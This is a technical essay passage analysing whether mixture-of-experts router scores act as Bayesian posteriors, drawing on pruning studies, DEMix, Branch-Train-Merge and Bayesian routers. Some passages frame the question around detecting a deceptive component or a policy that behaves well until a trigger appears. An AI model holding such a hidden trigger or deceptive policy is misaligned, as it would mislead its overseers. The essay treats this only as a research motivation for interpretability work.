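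This doesn't fully refute the posterior reading, because both treatments leave the ratios between the selected experts' weights unchanged. Someone could still hold that the ratios represent belief and that the total only scales the selected experts' combined output. But in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they would have to give up the idea that the applied weights are themselves probabilities.

The choice of score function has little to do with probability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model series of that name, replaces the previous version's sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function, $\sqrt{\log(1+e^{z})}$. For the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, this gives scores of 1.458, 1.146, 0.833 and 0.560, two of which exceed one. Dividing the top two by their sum would give fractions again, 0.560 and 0.440, as it would with any positive score function. In the first several blocks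 of the same models, a fixed hash function of the token's identity picks the experts. In those blocks, the word "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or loans, so the choice of experts cannot reflect evidence from the rest of the text.

### Averaging vectors pools predictions geometrically

The last layer is the easiest place to see what a gate score does to the prediction, because only a normalisation step and a linear map follow it. Ignore the normalisation for now and call the linear map $U$. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that the model would give to token $v$ if expert $i$ alone ran, with a weight of one. Its logits would be $U(x + E_i)$. If the weights add up to one, the logits of the full layer are

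$$U\Big(x + \sum_i g_i E_i\Big) = \sum_i g_i\, U(x + E_i) .$$

The layer therefore averages the logits of the single-expert predictions. Logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, and averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying powers:

$$P(v) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(v)^{g_i}}{\sum_u \prod_i P_i(u)^{g_i}} .$$

This is geometric pooling. The gate scores are exponents in a product, whereas in a linear mixture they are the shares of a sum.

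The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose an action either happens or doesn't, and component A gives it a probability of 0.001 while component B gives it 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the linear mixture gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9.1%. Geometric pooling averages the log odds instead, which are −6.907 under A and 2.197 under B. Their weighted average is −5.996, or a probability of about 0.25%.

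| Weight on B | Linear mixture | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 8.7% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 78% |

We can also infer the weights from the behaviour. If the action happens in 1% of cases and the two components stay fixed, a linear mixture fits that rate with a weight of 0.010 on B, while geometric pooling needs 0.254. Someone who read the second number as a degree of belief would overestimate the weight of B by a factor of about 25. In other cases, they could underestimate it. If A gives the action a probability of 0.3 and B gives only a one in a billion chance that it won't happen, a weight of 0.1 on B produces 37% under the linear mixture and 79% under geometric pooling.

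In the linear mixture, the responsibilities are beliefs about which expert produced the token. Geometric pooling also leaves no such hidden event, because the token comes from a single distribution, which all the experts that ran helped to shape.

Without the simplifying assumptions, the formula matches the gate scores less closely. If the weights add up to $s < 1$, as in OLMoE, the remaining exponent of $1 - s$ goes to the prediction the model would make with no routed expert. Normalisation divides the vector by its size before $U$ acts on it. If $r_i$ is the size of $x + E_i$ and $r$ is the size of the layer's actual output, the exponent on expert $i$ becomes $g_i r_i / r$. The prediction is still a weighted product, but the exponents now depend on vector sizes as well as scores, and usually add up to more than one.

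DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel copies of the residual stream. Before a layer's output reaches each copy, the model also multiplies that output by a number between 0 and 2, computed from the current state of the stream. An expert's effective weight is then its gate score times this number.

In earlier layers neither formula holds, because the output passes through attention and further feed-forward networks before it becomes a prediction. Consider a later neuron that outputs zero until its input exceeds 3, and outputs the excess after that. Suppose one expert alone would give it an input of 2 and another an input of 6. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the neuron receives 2.4 and outputs zero. Running the two experts separately and averaging the neuron's outputs with the same weights would give 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. With equal weights, the neuron outputs 1, while averaging separate runs would give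 1.5. An expert can therefore have no effect through this neuron at a small weight and a substantial effect at a somewhat larger one.

### The size of an expert's output

A score doesn't measure the size of the vector it multiplies. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.7 and 0.3 and outputs with lengths of 1 and 5. Their contributions to the residual stream have lengths of 0.7 and 1.5, so the expert with the lower score contributes more than twice as much. This can't happen in a linear mixture, because each component's probabilities add up to one.

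Work on expert pruning provides some evidence of how much this matters. Pruning deletes experts from a finished model to save memory, so researchers must choose the experts the model can best do without. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) ranks experts by score multiplied by output length, averaged over the tokens each expert receives. The paper compares this criterion with two others, the number of tokens an expert receives and the total length of its outputs, without retraining the models after pruning. The table gives average accuracy on code-generation tests.

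| Model and share of experts removed | Intact | Frequency | Output length | Score × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 25% | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3-30B, 50% | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 50% | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2, 50% | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

The choice of criterion makes no real difference when the smaller model is lightly pruned. Heavy pruning by frequency destroys the two large models' ability to write code, while heavy pruning by score times length preserves nearly all of it.

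Frequency and score differ somewhat, and *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them from each other and from output length. It also includes a criterion that adds up an expert's scores. The researchers removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts, using general web text to rank them. Ranking by summed scores gave an average benchmark result of 0.411, compared with 0.724 for the intact model. Score times length, averaged over tokens, gave 0.619. Average output length alone did best, at 0.707.

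*Summed* output length also gave 0.411, so much of the difference came from averaging over an expert's tokens, which stops rarely used experts from ranking low merely because they are rare. When Liu and colleagues ranked experts on text that matched the target task, criteria that included the score and the frequency often did best. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) likewise reports that frequency and average score are effective guides to an expert's importance. So the score carries some information about an expert's influence but does not measure it by itself.

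Even in a true mixture, of course, importance and belief are different things. Deleting a hypothesis with a weight of 0.9 costs nothing if the others predict the same. The formula for a rescaled layer has the same feature. *FN-Prune* (2026) works out the effect of removing expert $i$ and rescaling the others, before any replacement expert joins in. If $m$ is the weighted average of the selected experts' outputs, the layer's output changes by

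$$\frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,(m - E_i) .$$

Removing an expert whose output equals the average loses nothing, whatever the expert's score. The pruning results are therefore evidence against reading a score as a share of influence, which is a separate claim from reading it as a degree of belief. A developer who wanted to know from the scores how much a deceptive component affected the output would need the influence reading to be true as well.

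Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, also consider pairs of experts. Their criterion penalizes deleting two experts that run together and make large contributions. It ranked first on average across 54 combinations of model, data, benchmark and pruning rate, while pruning by frequency came last in 43 of them. They conclude that experts cooperate, and report that the pair terms average 33% of the size of the single-expert terms. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pair terms multiply vector lengths and ignore direction, so two experts that ran together and largely cancelled each other would also produce a large term. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that a layer's experts are more like parts of a joint computation than competing accounts of the token.

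Some designers treat the weights purely as a way to control vector length. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) notes that averaging shrinks vectors. If $k$ experts have roughly uncorrelated outputs of the same length and equal weights that add up to one, their average is shorter than each output by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or about 2.8 for eight experts. To correct this, the paper multiplies each output by the square root of its gate score. Weights of 0.731 and 0.269 become 0.855 and 0.519, which add up to 1.374 but whose squares add up to one. If there is a shared expert, the design also multiplies the final sum by $1/\sqrt{2}$. These steps help keep vector length constant, but they would make no sense for averaging probabilities.

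### Cooperative training and the modern gradient

In the original model, training rewarded an expert for being right on its own. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (Ahn and Sentis, 2020) uses both this kind of training and its opposite in one system, which predicts the motion of simulated robots. In one example, a cart sometimes hits an elastic wall. The cart is either touching the wall or not, so the upper gate chooses between two competing components, each of which has to predict the whole motion. Within each component, a lower gate blends a physics equation with a neural network that corrects the equation's errors, and only the blend has to be accurate.

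For a target $t$, expert outputs $f_i$ and a blend $m = \sum_i g_i f_i$, the cooperative loss is $\|t - m\|^2$ and the competitive loss is $\sum_i g_i \|t - f_i\|^2$. They differ by exactly the spread of the experts around their blend:

$$\sum_i g_i \|t - f_i\|^2 = \|t - m\|^2 + \sum_i g_i \|f_i - m\|^2 .$$

In the earlier example with a target of 10 and two equally weighted outputs of 8 and 14, the cooperative loss is 1, the spread is 9 and the competitive loss is 10. Unlike cooperative training, competitive training penalises experts for missing the target even when their errors cancel.

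The experts in a language model's layers are trained cooperatively. The prediction depends on the selected experts only through their weighted sum, and no expert has its own target, so an expert's output may be useless or even harmful except in combination with the others. Making each expert learn only from its own weighted performance takes a deliberate change to training, such as the method described in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026), which stops the diversity term from updating the experts.

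The same difference appears in how the router learns. Let $L$ be the log probability of the token that actually came next, and let $d$ be its gradient with respect to the layer's output, meaning the direction in which a small change to the output would raise $L$ fastest. For weights that add up to one over the selected set $S$, a change in the logit $z_i$ changes the average output $m$ by $g_i(E_i - m)$. This gives

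$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = g_i\; d \cdot (E_i - m), \qquad m = \sum_{j \in S} g_j E_j .$$

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive this expression, with the sign reversed because they minimise a loss. The classical signal, $h_i - g_i$, has a similar shape when written out:

$$h_i - g_i = g_i \left( \frac{P_i(y)}{\sum_j g_j P_j(y)} - 1 \right) .$$

Both signals multiply the gate score by a comparison between expert $i$ and the average, so both are zero when the experts agree. The classical comparison is about how well the expert predicted, while the modern one is about whether moving the blend slightly towards the expert's output would help.

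The modern and classical signals can have opposite signs. Suppose the outputs are single numbers, the target is 13, and two experts output 11 and 30 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The blend is 12.9. With half the squared error as the loss, $d$ is 0.1, and the modern signal for the second expert is 0.1 × 0.1 × (30 − 12.9), or +0.171. Its score rises even though its output missed the target by 17. In the classical model with Gaussian experts of unit variance, its responsibility would be practically zero, so its signal would be about −0.1 and its score would fall.

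If the experts stay fixed and this input keeps coming up, cooperative training settles on a weight of about 0.105 for the second expert, because that brings the blend to exactly 13. Classical training would take the weight to zero. The score of 0.105 is the coefficient that makes the sum correct, and it can't be read as a 10.5% chance that the second expert is right, because that expert is never right.

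When the weights are rescaled, an unselected expert gets no signal from the token. It does get one in a model that uses raw softmax scores, such as OLMoE, because its logit is part of the denominator of every other score. The signal for unselected expert $j$ is $-p_j\, d \cdot m$, where $p_j$ is its softmax score and $m$ is here the weighted sum of the selected outputs. Its logit goes up whenever a smaller contribution from the selected experts would improve the prediction. Because the expert never ran, its score can rise without any evidence about what it would have contributed.

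Running a single expert is the design closest to choosing one hypothesis, and it seems to train the router worst. If the model rescales that expert's weight, the weight is always one, $E_i$ equals $m$, and the next-token signal to the router is zero. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) report that, across more than 2,000 training runs, models with one active expert did worse than the trend for the others would predict. They suggest this is because each token updates only one row of the router's matrix, so the rows can't adjust to one another.

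### One posterior or many

OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 4.4 billion possible sets. Across its 16 layers, one token has about $10^{154}$ possible routes. Qwen3-30B has about 1.4 trillion possible sets in each of its 48 layers. A posterior can cover a huge space of hypotheses, but it is a single distribution. For each token, OLMoE produces 16 separate lists of scores and Qwen3-30B produces 48.

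There is no rule for choosing which layer's list of probabilities would be the posterior. The last layer has the simplest relation to the prediction, but much of the model's computation has already happened by then. Averaging over layers would require matching their experts, and the numbering doesn't provide a match. As Rastegar notes, relabeling a gate's experts and its outputs together doesn't change any prediction. Because each layer can be relabeled separately, expert 7 in layer 3 is no more related to expert 7 in layer 20 than to any other expert there.

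There is better precedent for multiplying scores across layers. In Jordan and Jacobs's tree of gates, each data point follows one path, and the product of the scores along the path is the prior probability of following it. One could define a similar model for a transformer by drawing a single expert in each layer with probability equal to its score. With 64 experts in each of 16 layers, it would have $64^{16}$ paths, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, and its prediction would be a linear mixture over all of them. The scores would be probabilities in that model, but an actual transformer makes one pass, using the scores to average the experts' outputs at each layer and passing the average on.

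Another problem is that different routes can produce the same predictions. Jin and colleagues show that if two experts produce the same output for a token and would receive the same weight, swapping one for the other leaves every next-token probability unchanged. They also describe how the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can select different experts for the same token, even with identical parameters, because small numerical differences can change the experts' ranking. A posterior over accounts of the model's behaviour should not depend on rounding in this way, unless those accounts predict nearly the same thing.

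### When a layer does behave like a mixture

There is a good reply to much of this. Over a short enough distance every smooth function is nearly straight, and for a straight function it makes no difference whether one averages before or after applying it. Let $F$ be the probability of some outcome as a function of the experts' combined output, with everything else fixed. If the experts' outputs are close together compared with the distance over which $F$ bends, then

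$$F\Big(\sum_i g_i E_i\Big) \approx \sum_i g_i\, F(E_i) .$$

The right-hand side is a linear mixture weighted by the gate scores. The approximation can hold in any layer, as long as no expert's output pushes a later component across a threshold, such as the point at which a neuron switches on or a later router selects different experts.

The training signals also become similar when the differences are small. In that case, $d \cdot (E_i - m)$ is approximately the gain in log probability from replacing the blend with expert $i$ alone, which is approximately the bracket in the classical formula. The modern gradient then pushes the scores towards the responsibilities, much as in the original model.

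Suppose component A has weight 0.9 and gives an outcome a probability of 0.20, while component B has weight 0.1 and gives it 0.25. The linear mixture gives the outcome a probability of 0.2050, and geometric pooling gives it 0.2046. If the outcome occurs, the signal to B's logit is 0.0220 under the classical rule and 0.0206 under the modern one. These differences are small enough that the layer is a mixture for practical purposes.

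With the earlier probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9, the approximation fails badly, and the two predictions differ by a factor of 37. The training signals also differ when the action doesn't happen. The classical signal to B's logit is −0.089, because B gave the action a high probability. The modern signal is −0.002, because the blend gave the action very little probability, so there is little error to correct. A classical gate would quickly lower B's weight after such cases, while a modern router would hardly change it.

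The reply is therefore strongest where the experts barely differ. This may well be common within a single layer of a deep network, since each layer often changes the residual stream only modestly. But an expert that only shifts a probability from 0.20 to 0.25 changes too little to count as a policy that behaves well in one situation and badly in another. Differences that large would probably have to build up over many layers, and even if the approximation holds for each layer, the combined change may be too large for it.

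## Models whose weights are posteriors by design

Some language models explicitly compute a weight for each hypothesis by applying Bayes' rule to the text so far, which makes them a useful standard of comparison for ordinary routers. Each weight is a running total of evidence. An expert that raises a probability from 0.20 to 0.25 has little effect on one prediction, but a thousand such differences would be strong evidence about which of two accounts of a text is correct.

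### How a hypothesis weight behaves

Let $h$ be an account of a whole text, such as "this is a court opinion", and let $P_h(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability it gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Bayes' rule updates the weight on $h$ with each token:

$$w_t(h) = \frac{w_{t-1}(h)\, P_h(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{h'} w_{t-1}(h')\, P_{h'}(x_t \mid x_{<t})} .$$

With two hypotheses, A and B, each token multiplies the odds on A by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under A divided by its probability under B. If the odds start even and every token has a ratio of 1.2, the first token raises the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.545. After 20 tokens, the odds are $1.2^{20}$, or about 38 to one, and the weight is about 0.975. The 21st token adds only 0.004. A token with the same probability under both hypotheses leaves the weight unchanged, however unusual the token is.

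Real evidence is less one-sided. Suppose the next token is always "yes" or "no", and A gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 while B gives it 0.5. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favor of A by 1.2, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.8. If A is correct, the log odds rise by about 0.020 per token on average, so the weight on A typically takes about 180 tokens to reach 0.975. The weight fluctuates but settles near one as evidence accumulates.

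A hypothesis weight also has no predictable drift. Before anyone tasted the soup, the weight on Ben was 0.3. There was a 22% chance of a salty soup, which would raise the weight to 0.682, and a 78% chance of a normal one, which would lower it to 0.192. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is again 0.3. If we could predict that the weight on Ben would rise, we should already have raised it. In general,

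$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w_t(h) \mid x_{<t}\,] = w_{t-1}(h) ,$$

where the average runs over possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the mixture gives them. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The property holds for text drawn from the mixture itself. Someone who already knew that A was correct could predict that its weight would tend to rise.

The martingale property also limits how much a weight can move. It implies that the average squared change at each step equals the average fall in $w(1-w)$:

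$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,(w_t - w_{t-1})^2\,] = w_{t-1}(1-w_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,w_t(1-w_t)\,] .$$

Over a text of any length, the squared changes in a hypothesis weight add up to at most $w_0(1-w_0)$ on average, which is never more than 0.25. A score that alternates between 0.2 and 0.5 has a squared change of 0.09 at every token, so the sum passes 0.25 after three tokens. A hypothesis weight might do this in an occasional text, but not on average.

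### One source for everything, or a new source for each item

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by that model's posterior probability. It is easily confused with other ways of combining models, and *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) explains the difference. The note responds to a comparison by Domingos, which found that Bayesian averaging did worse than other combination methods on benchmark data and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka replied that Bayesian averaging is a form of "soft model selection". It assumes that one of the models produced all the data, and its weights represent uncertainty about which one. Combination methods enlarge the set of hypotheses, because a blend of two models can describe data that neither model describes alone.

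Suppose a text has 60 French sentences and 40 English ones in random order, and we have one model of each language. Each sentence is 100 times as probable under the model that matches it. After 100 sentences, the odds in favour of French are $100^{60}/100^{40}$, or $10^{40}$ to one, so the Bayesian average predicts with near certainty that the next sentence will be French. A model that draws a language afresh for each sentence would instead learn shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and predict much better. Its 0.6 is the proportion of sentences that are French, not a 60% degree of belief that the whole text is French.

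The 1991 mixture of experts draws an expert separately for each data point, so it belongs with the model that learns proportions. Safety researchers are usually interested in hypotheses that cover a whole conversation or a whole model. For example, a policy of behaving well until a certain trigger appears is the same hypothesis before and after the trigger. The behaviour it predicts changes when the trigger appears, but its weight changes only if the text is more or less probable under that policy than under the other hypotheses.

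### DEMix: experts that stand for sources of text

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built DEMix, a mixture-of-experts language model that applies Bayes' rule to its experts. They collected about 74 billion words from eight sources, which they call domains: news sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Every feed-forward layer in DEMix has eight experts, one for each domain.

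DEMix uses the source of a training document, rather than a trained router, to choose the expert. The legal expert in each layer therefore processes every token of a court opinion with a weight of one, and the other experts don't run. The domains share all other parameters, including the attention layers. Every expert trains on the same amount of text, so DEMix doesn't need load balancing.

This design gives each expert a definite meaning and matches the experts across layers. It also supplies the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. With the legal experts running throughout, the network is a complete language model for court opinions and assigns a probability to any text. If $P_j(x_{<t})$ is the probability of the text so far with the experts for domain $j$ running, and $\pi_j$ is the prior for that domain, the weight on the domain is

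$$g_j = \frac{\pi_j\, P_j(x_{<t})}{\sum_i \pi_i\, P_i(x_{<t})} .$$

The researchers tried three priors. The uniform prior gives each domain one eighth at the start of every block of 1,024 tokens. The updating prior is a moving average of the posteriors at the ends of earlier blocks, with each block weighted 0.3 times as much as the one after it. The cached prior comes from running the model on 100 blocks of similar text beforehand and stays fixed.

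The updating prior departs from strict Bayesian updating, which would use only the latest block's posterior as the next prior. After many blocks, the moving average gives about 70% of the weight to the latest block and 21% to the one before. Suppose a medical block comes before a legal one, and the posterior puts almost all its weight on the correct domain each time. Strict updating would begin the next block with almost no weight on medicine, while the moving average begins with about 0.21. This lets the model recover quickly if the text returns to medicine, which is sensible when the source can change between blocks. Gururangan and colleagues give a more practical reason for the decay, which is that early estimates are noisy and the posteriors usually need about 50 blocks to become stable.

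They tested the model on eight new domains, including computer code, old books, tweets and restaurant reviews. The table gives average perplexity. The sizes count only the parameters used when one expert per layer is running.

| Method | 125M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary model, equal data from each domain | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| DEMix, best single expert | 28.8 | 21.1 |
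| DEMix, equal weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| DEMix, posterior with uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| DEMix, posterior with updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| DEMix, posterior with cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

The last four rows use the same experts and differ only in the weights given to them. For the small model, replacing equal weights with posterior weights lowers perplexity from 27.2 to between 21.4 and 24.5, so the posterior weights carry useful information about the text. DEMix's advantage over an ordinary model shrinks as model size grows. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best version of DEMix has a perplexity only 0.1 lower than an ordinary model trained on equal data from each domain.

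There is also good evidence that each expert holds knowledge of the domain it is labeled with. Removing a domain's expert from the small model raised average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5. Retraining the whole model without the domain gave 30.6, only slightly worse. Removing an expert doesn't erase everything the model learned about its domain, though, because the shared parameters were also trained on that domain.

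### Beliefs or proportions

The weights for Reddit text in the 1.3-billion-parameter model were about 80% on Reddit, 11% on web pages and 8% on news articles. The 80% makes more sense as the proportion of text that resembles the Reddit training data than as confidence that the text came from Reddit. If one expert's perplexity on a block is 5% lower than another's, the odds in its favour after 1,024 tokens are more than $10^{21}$ to one, so a weight that measured confidence would be unlikely to stay near 80%.

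The perplexities for Reddit support this reading. The Reddit expert alone had a perplexity of 30.6, while the mixture with a cached prior had 28.1. If the Reddit expert described Reddit text correctly, no mixture could beat it on average. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the domains are less distinct than their labels imply. Reddit comments vary widely, and an expert trained on news or web pages probably suits some of them better. In Minka's terms, some of the gain comes from combining the experts rather than from identifying the right one.

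It is also unclear what DEMix averages. The main equation is a linear mixture in which each weight multiplies an expert's prediction of the next word, but a figure caption describes a weighted mixture of expert outputs that produces a hidden representation. If the caption is right, the weights would still be posteriors, but they would multiply vectors inside the network, as gate scores do.

The reported perplexities don't fit exact averaging of predictions over whole blocks. The probability of a block under the uniform prior is the plain average of its probabilities under the eight experts. For any other prior $\pi$,

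$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_j P_j(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8}\sum_j \pi_j\, P_j(x) .$$

Choosing the uniform prior can therefore lower the probability of a block by at most a factor of eight. Over 1,024 tokens, this raises perplexity by at most about 0.2%. But perplexity in the small model was 14% higher with the uniform prior than with the cached one. The implementation that produced these results must have departed from the exact Bayesian formula in DEMix's design, perhaps by mixing hidden outputs or by calculating the posterior from much less text.

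### Branch-Train-Merge

The later *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) removes the ambiguity about what the weights multiply by making each expert a complete language model that shares no parameters with the others. Li, Gururangan and colleagues first trained one model on mixed text, copied it once for each domain, and continued training each copy on its own domain. The system predicts by averaging the experts' output probabilities, weighted by the posterior over domains. Here the domain is a property of the whole sequence, whereas the DEMix equations have a domain variable for each word.

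Branch-Train-Merge is a linear mixture with hypothesis weights in the full sense, at least within a sequence. The experts are competing hypotheses about where the text came from. Each makes its own prediction, and its weight changes in proportion to how well it predicted the text. The researchers compared the system with DEMix and an ordinary model after the same number of training updates. Across all 16 domains, average perplexity in the smallest models was 22.5 for the ordinary model, 20.8 for DEMix and 19.8 for Branch-Train-Merge. In the largest models, it was 16.3, 15.6 and 14.6, respectively. Some of the gain may come from having more parameters, since the largest versions have 1.3, 7 and 10.4 billion.

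The data each expert is trained on matters as well as the number of experts. An ensemble trained on random divisions of the data did not perform well, even though it combined several models in the same way. If every expert learns from the same kind of text, their likelihoods differ little and the posterior stays close to the prior.

Li and colleagues also used the posterior weights to average the experts' parameters, producing a single model that needs only as much compute to run as one expert. This merged model beat the ordinary one at every size, and its performance approached that of the full ensemble as the number of domains grew. Its predictions are not a linear mixture of the experts' predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Both versions compute the weights the same way, so a number can be a posterior probability without being used to average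 predictions.

Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025), in *HDEE*, extended the method to experts of different sizes and training lengths. Of the several priors they tried, a uniform one worked best. The choice should matter little when the averaging is exact, because with three experts, a uniform prior lowers the probability of a whole sequence by at most a factor of three compared with any other prior.

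Results from Ersoy and colleagues also show the weights settling on one expert. They built three versions of an ensemble, keeping the same expert for Wikipedia topics but changing the other two. Perplexity on the history domain was 68.8 in all three versions. They attribute this to the posterior, which let the Wikipedia expert dominate the output.

Exact Bayesian updating requires a likelihood from every expert, so every expert has to process the text, which sparse routing is meant to avoid. Li and colleagues found that the posterior usually concentrates on a few experts, and they suggest running only those to save computation.

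### Routers with explicit posteriors

Several recent methods add Bayesian inference to the router. The word "posterior" is accurate here, but the methods define posteriors over different quantities, and none defines one over explanations of a whole text.

*Variational routing* concerns the logits for one token. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, replace each fixed set of logits with a Gaussian distribution. A small network computes its mean and covariance from the token vector $x$. If $z$ stands for the logits and $y$ for the correct answer, training maximises

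$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\,[\log P(y \mid z, x)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) .$$

The first term rewards logits that lead to correct answers. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance between the learned distribution $q$ and a prior $p$, a unit-variance Gaussian centred on the original router's logits. At inference, the method draws several sets of logits, applies the softmax to each, averages the scores and selects the top k experts.

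Suppose the original router gives two experts logits of 2 and 1, and therefore scores of 0.731 and 0.269. If the difference between the logits is instead equally likely to be 3 or −1, it still averages 1, but the first expert's score is either 0.953 or 0.269, which averages 0.611. Uncertainty about the logits thus makes the weights more even. The 0.611 still multiplies an expert's output vector, and the correct answer affects the distribution over logits only through training. During use, the token vector alone determines that distribution, so no weight carries forward from one token to the next except through what the token vector already contains.

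Li and Wicker also propose a method that needs less computation. It divides all the logits by a temperature, a positive number that a small network computes for each token. The router then draws experts at random according to the resulting scores. For logits of 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 changes the scores from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.622 and 0.378. The uncertainty is now about which experts to select, but the method can only make the original scores sharper or flatter.

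The researchers measured calibration on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers but only 70% of them are right, that group has a gap of 0.20. The table gives the error for three mixture-of-experts models. Dropout, in the third row, randomly switches off some of the router's inputs.

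| Router | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.252 | 0.127 | 0.168 |
| Random selection, one fixed temperature | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Uncertain router weights (dropout) | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| Uncertain logits, with correlations | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| Learned temperature | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.060 |

With uncertain logits, the calibration error of the models' final answers fell by 94% on Granite, 89% on Qwen and 68% on DeepSeek, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.006. Checking the calibration of the gate scores themselves would require labels for which expert was correct. Even the fixed temperature, which involves no Bayesian inference, more than halved the error on Granite, though accuracy dropped from 0.746 to 0.716. Better-calibrated answers are therefore weak evidence that the gate scores have become degrees of belief about experts.

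Li and Wicker also tested whether uncertainty in the router could identify questions from unfamiliar subjects, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The evenness of the ordinary Granite router's scores gave 0.652 on average, while the total variance of the uncertain logits gave 0.749. The ordinary router's scores therefore contain some information about unfamiliarity, but explicit uncertainty about the logits contains more.

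*Posteriors over the router's weights* are closer to textbook Bayesian statistics. In the thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, the hypotheses are possible values of the router's weight matrix, and the evidence is the fine-tuning data. The routing weights are the softmax scores averaged over several plausible matrices. The thesis compares three approximations: dropout, a Gaussian fitted to matrices from successive training steps, and a set of ten separately trained routers. It also develops early versions of the methods with uncertain logits and a learned temperature. On Granite and OpenBookQA, its best logit method cut calibration error by more than 94%. The thesis and the later paper share a first author and much of their method, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

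In one of the thesis's preliminary experiments, random selection at a temperature of 0.3 was applied to one layer at a time. It lowered calibration error with little effect on accuracy when applied to most middle and later layers, but substantially reduced accuracy when applied to either of the first two. The benefit seems to come partly from making the model less overconfident, which could happen even if the original scores weren't meaningful as probabilities.

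*DirMoE* (2026) has separate posteriors over which experts are active for a token and what share each one gets, two decisions that a softmax combines. One part of the router selects the experts, and another draws their shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of positive fractions that add up to one. The Bayesian part of the training objective rewards routing weights from which a small decoder can reconstruct the token vector. The token vector is therefore the evidence for these posteriors, as it is for posteriors over input clusters, although the model also trains on next-token prediction.

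Calibration has another meaning in DirMoE. A developer chooses the average share $m$ that the $k$ active experts should receive out of $E$ experts, and sets the ratio between the Dirichlet parameters of active and inactive experts to

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{active}}}{\alpha_{\text{inactive}}} = \frac{m}{1-m} \cdot \frac{E-k}{k} .$$

With eight experts, two of them active and a target share of 90%, the ratio is 27. This ratio controls how concentrated the weights are, but it doesn't ensure that a choice weighted 0.9 is correct nine times out of ten. In a model based on a 185-million-parameter network, DirMoE averaged 41.13% on seven language benchmarks, compared with 39.47% for a standard router. This result supports DirMoE as a routing method but doesn't show what the individual weights mean.

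Bariletto and colleagues' theory concerns posteriors over entire mixture models. Each hypothesis specifies the gate's parameters, the experts' parameters and possibly the number of experts, and the evidence is a whole data set of inputs and outputs. This is Bayesian model averaging as Minka describes it, because the theory assumes that one such model produced all the data. Within each candidate model, the gate score is still the probability of drawing an expert for one input.

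The posterior provably concentrates on the correct distribution of outputs as the number of data points $n$ grows, with an error of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. If the model has the right number of experts and they satisfy certain conditions, the error in the parameters shrinks at the same rate. When several fitted experts together approximate one true expert, the rate for that expert's parameters slows to $(\log n / n)^{1/4}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes about four times as much data at the faster rate and 16 times as much at the slower one. The theory covers models that run every expert on every input and does not yet cover sparse routing. Even in this favourable setting, a model can predict well long before its individual experts' roles can be identified.

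### Could an ordinary router contain a hypothesis weight?

An ordinary router could output hypothesis weights without doing any Bayesian updating itself, because its input, the token vector $x$, already carries information from earlier tokens. Suppose the residual stream contains the running log odds of two hypotheses, $\ell_t$, along some direction $v$, so that $v \cdot x = \ell_t$. If the router's weight vectors for two experts differ by $v$, their logits differ by $\ell_t$. Starting from even odds, 20 tokens that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 bring $\ell_t$ to about 3.65, and a softmax over the two experts gives 0.975, the correct weight for the favored hypothesis.

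This is a serious objection to any argument from architecture alone. It makes the question empirical, and the defining properties of a hypothesis weight suggest how to test it.

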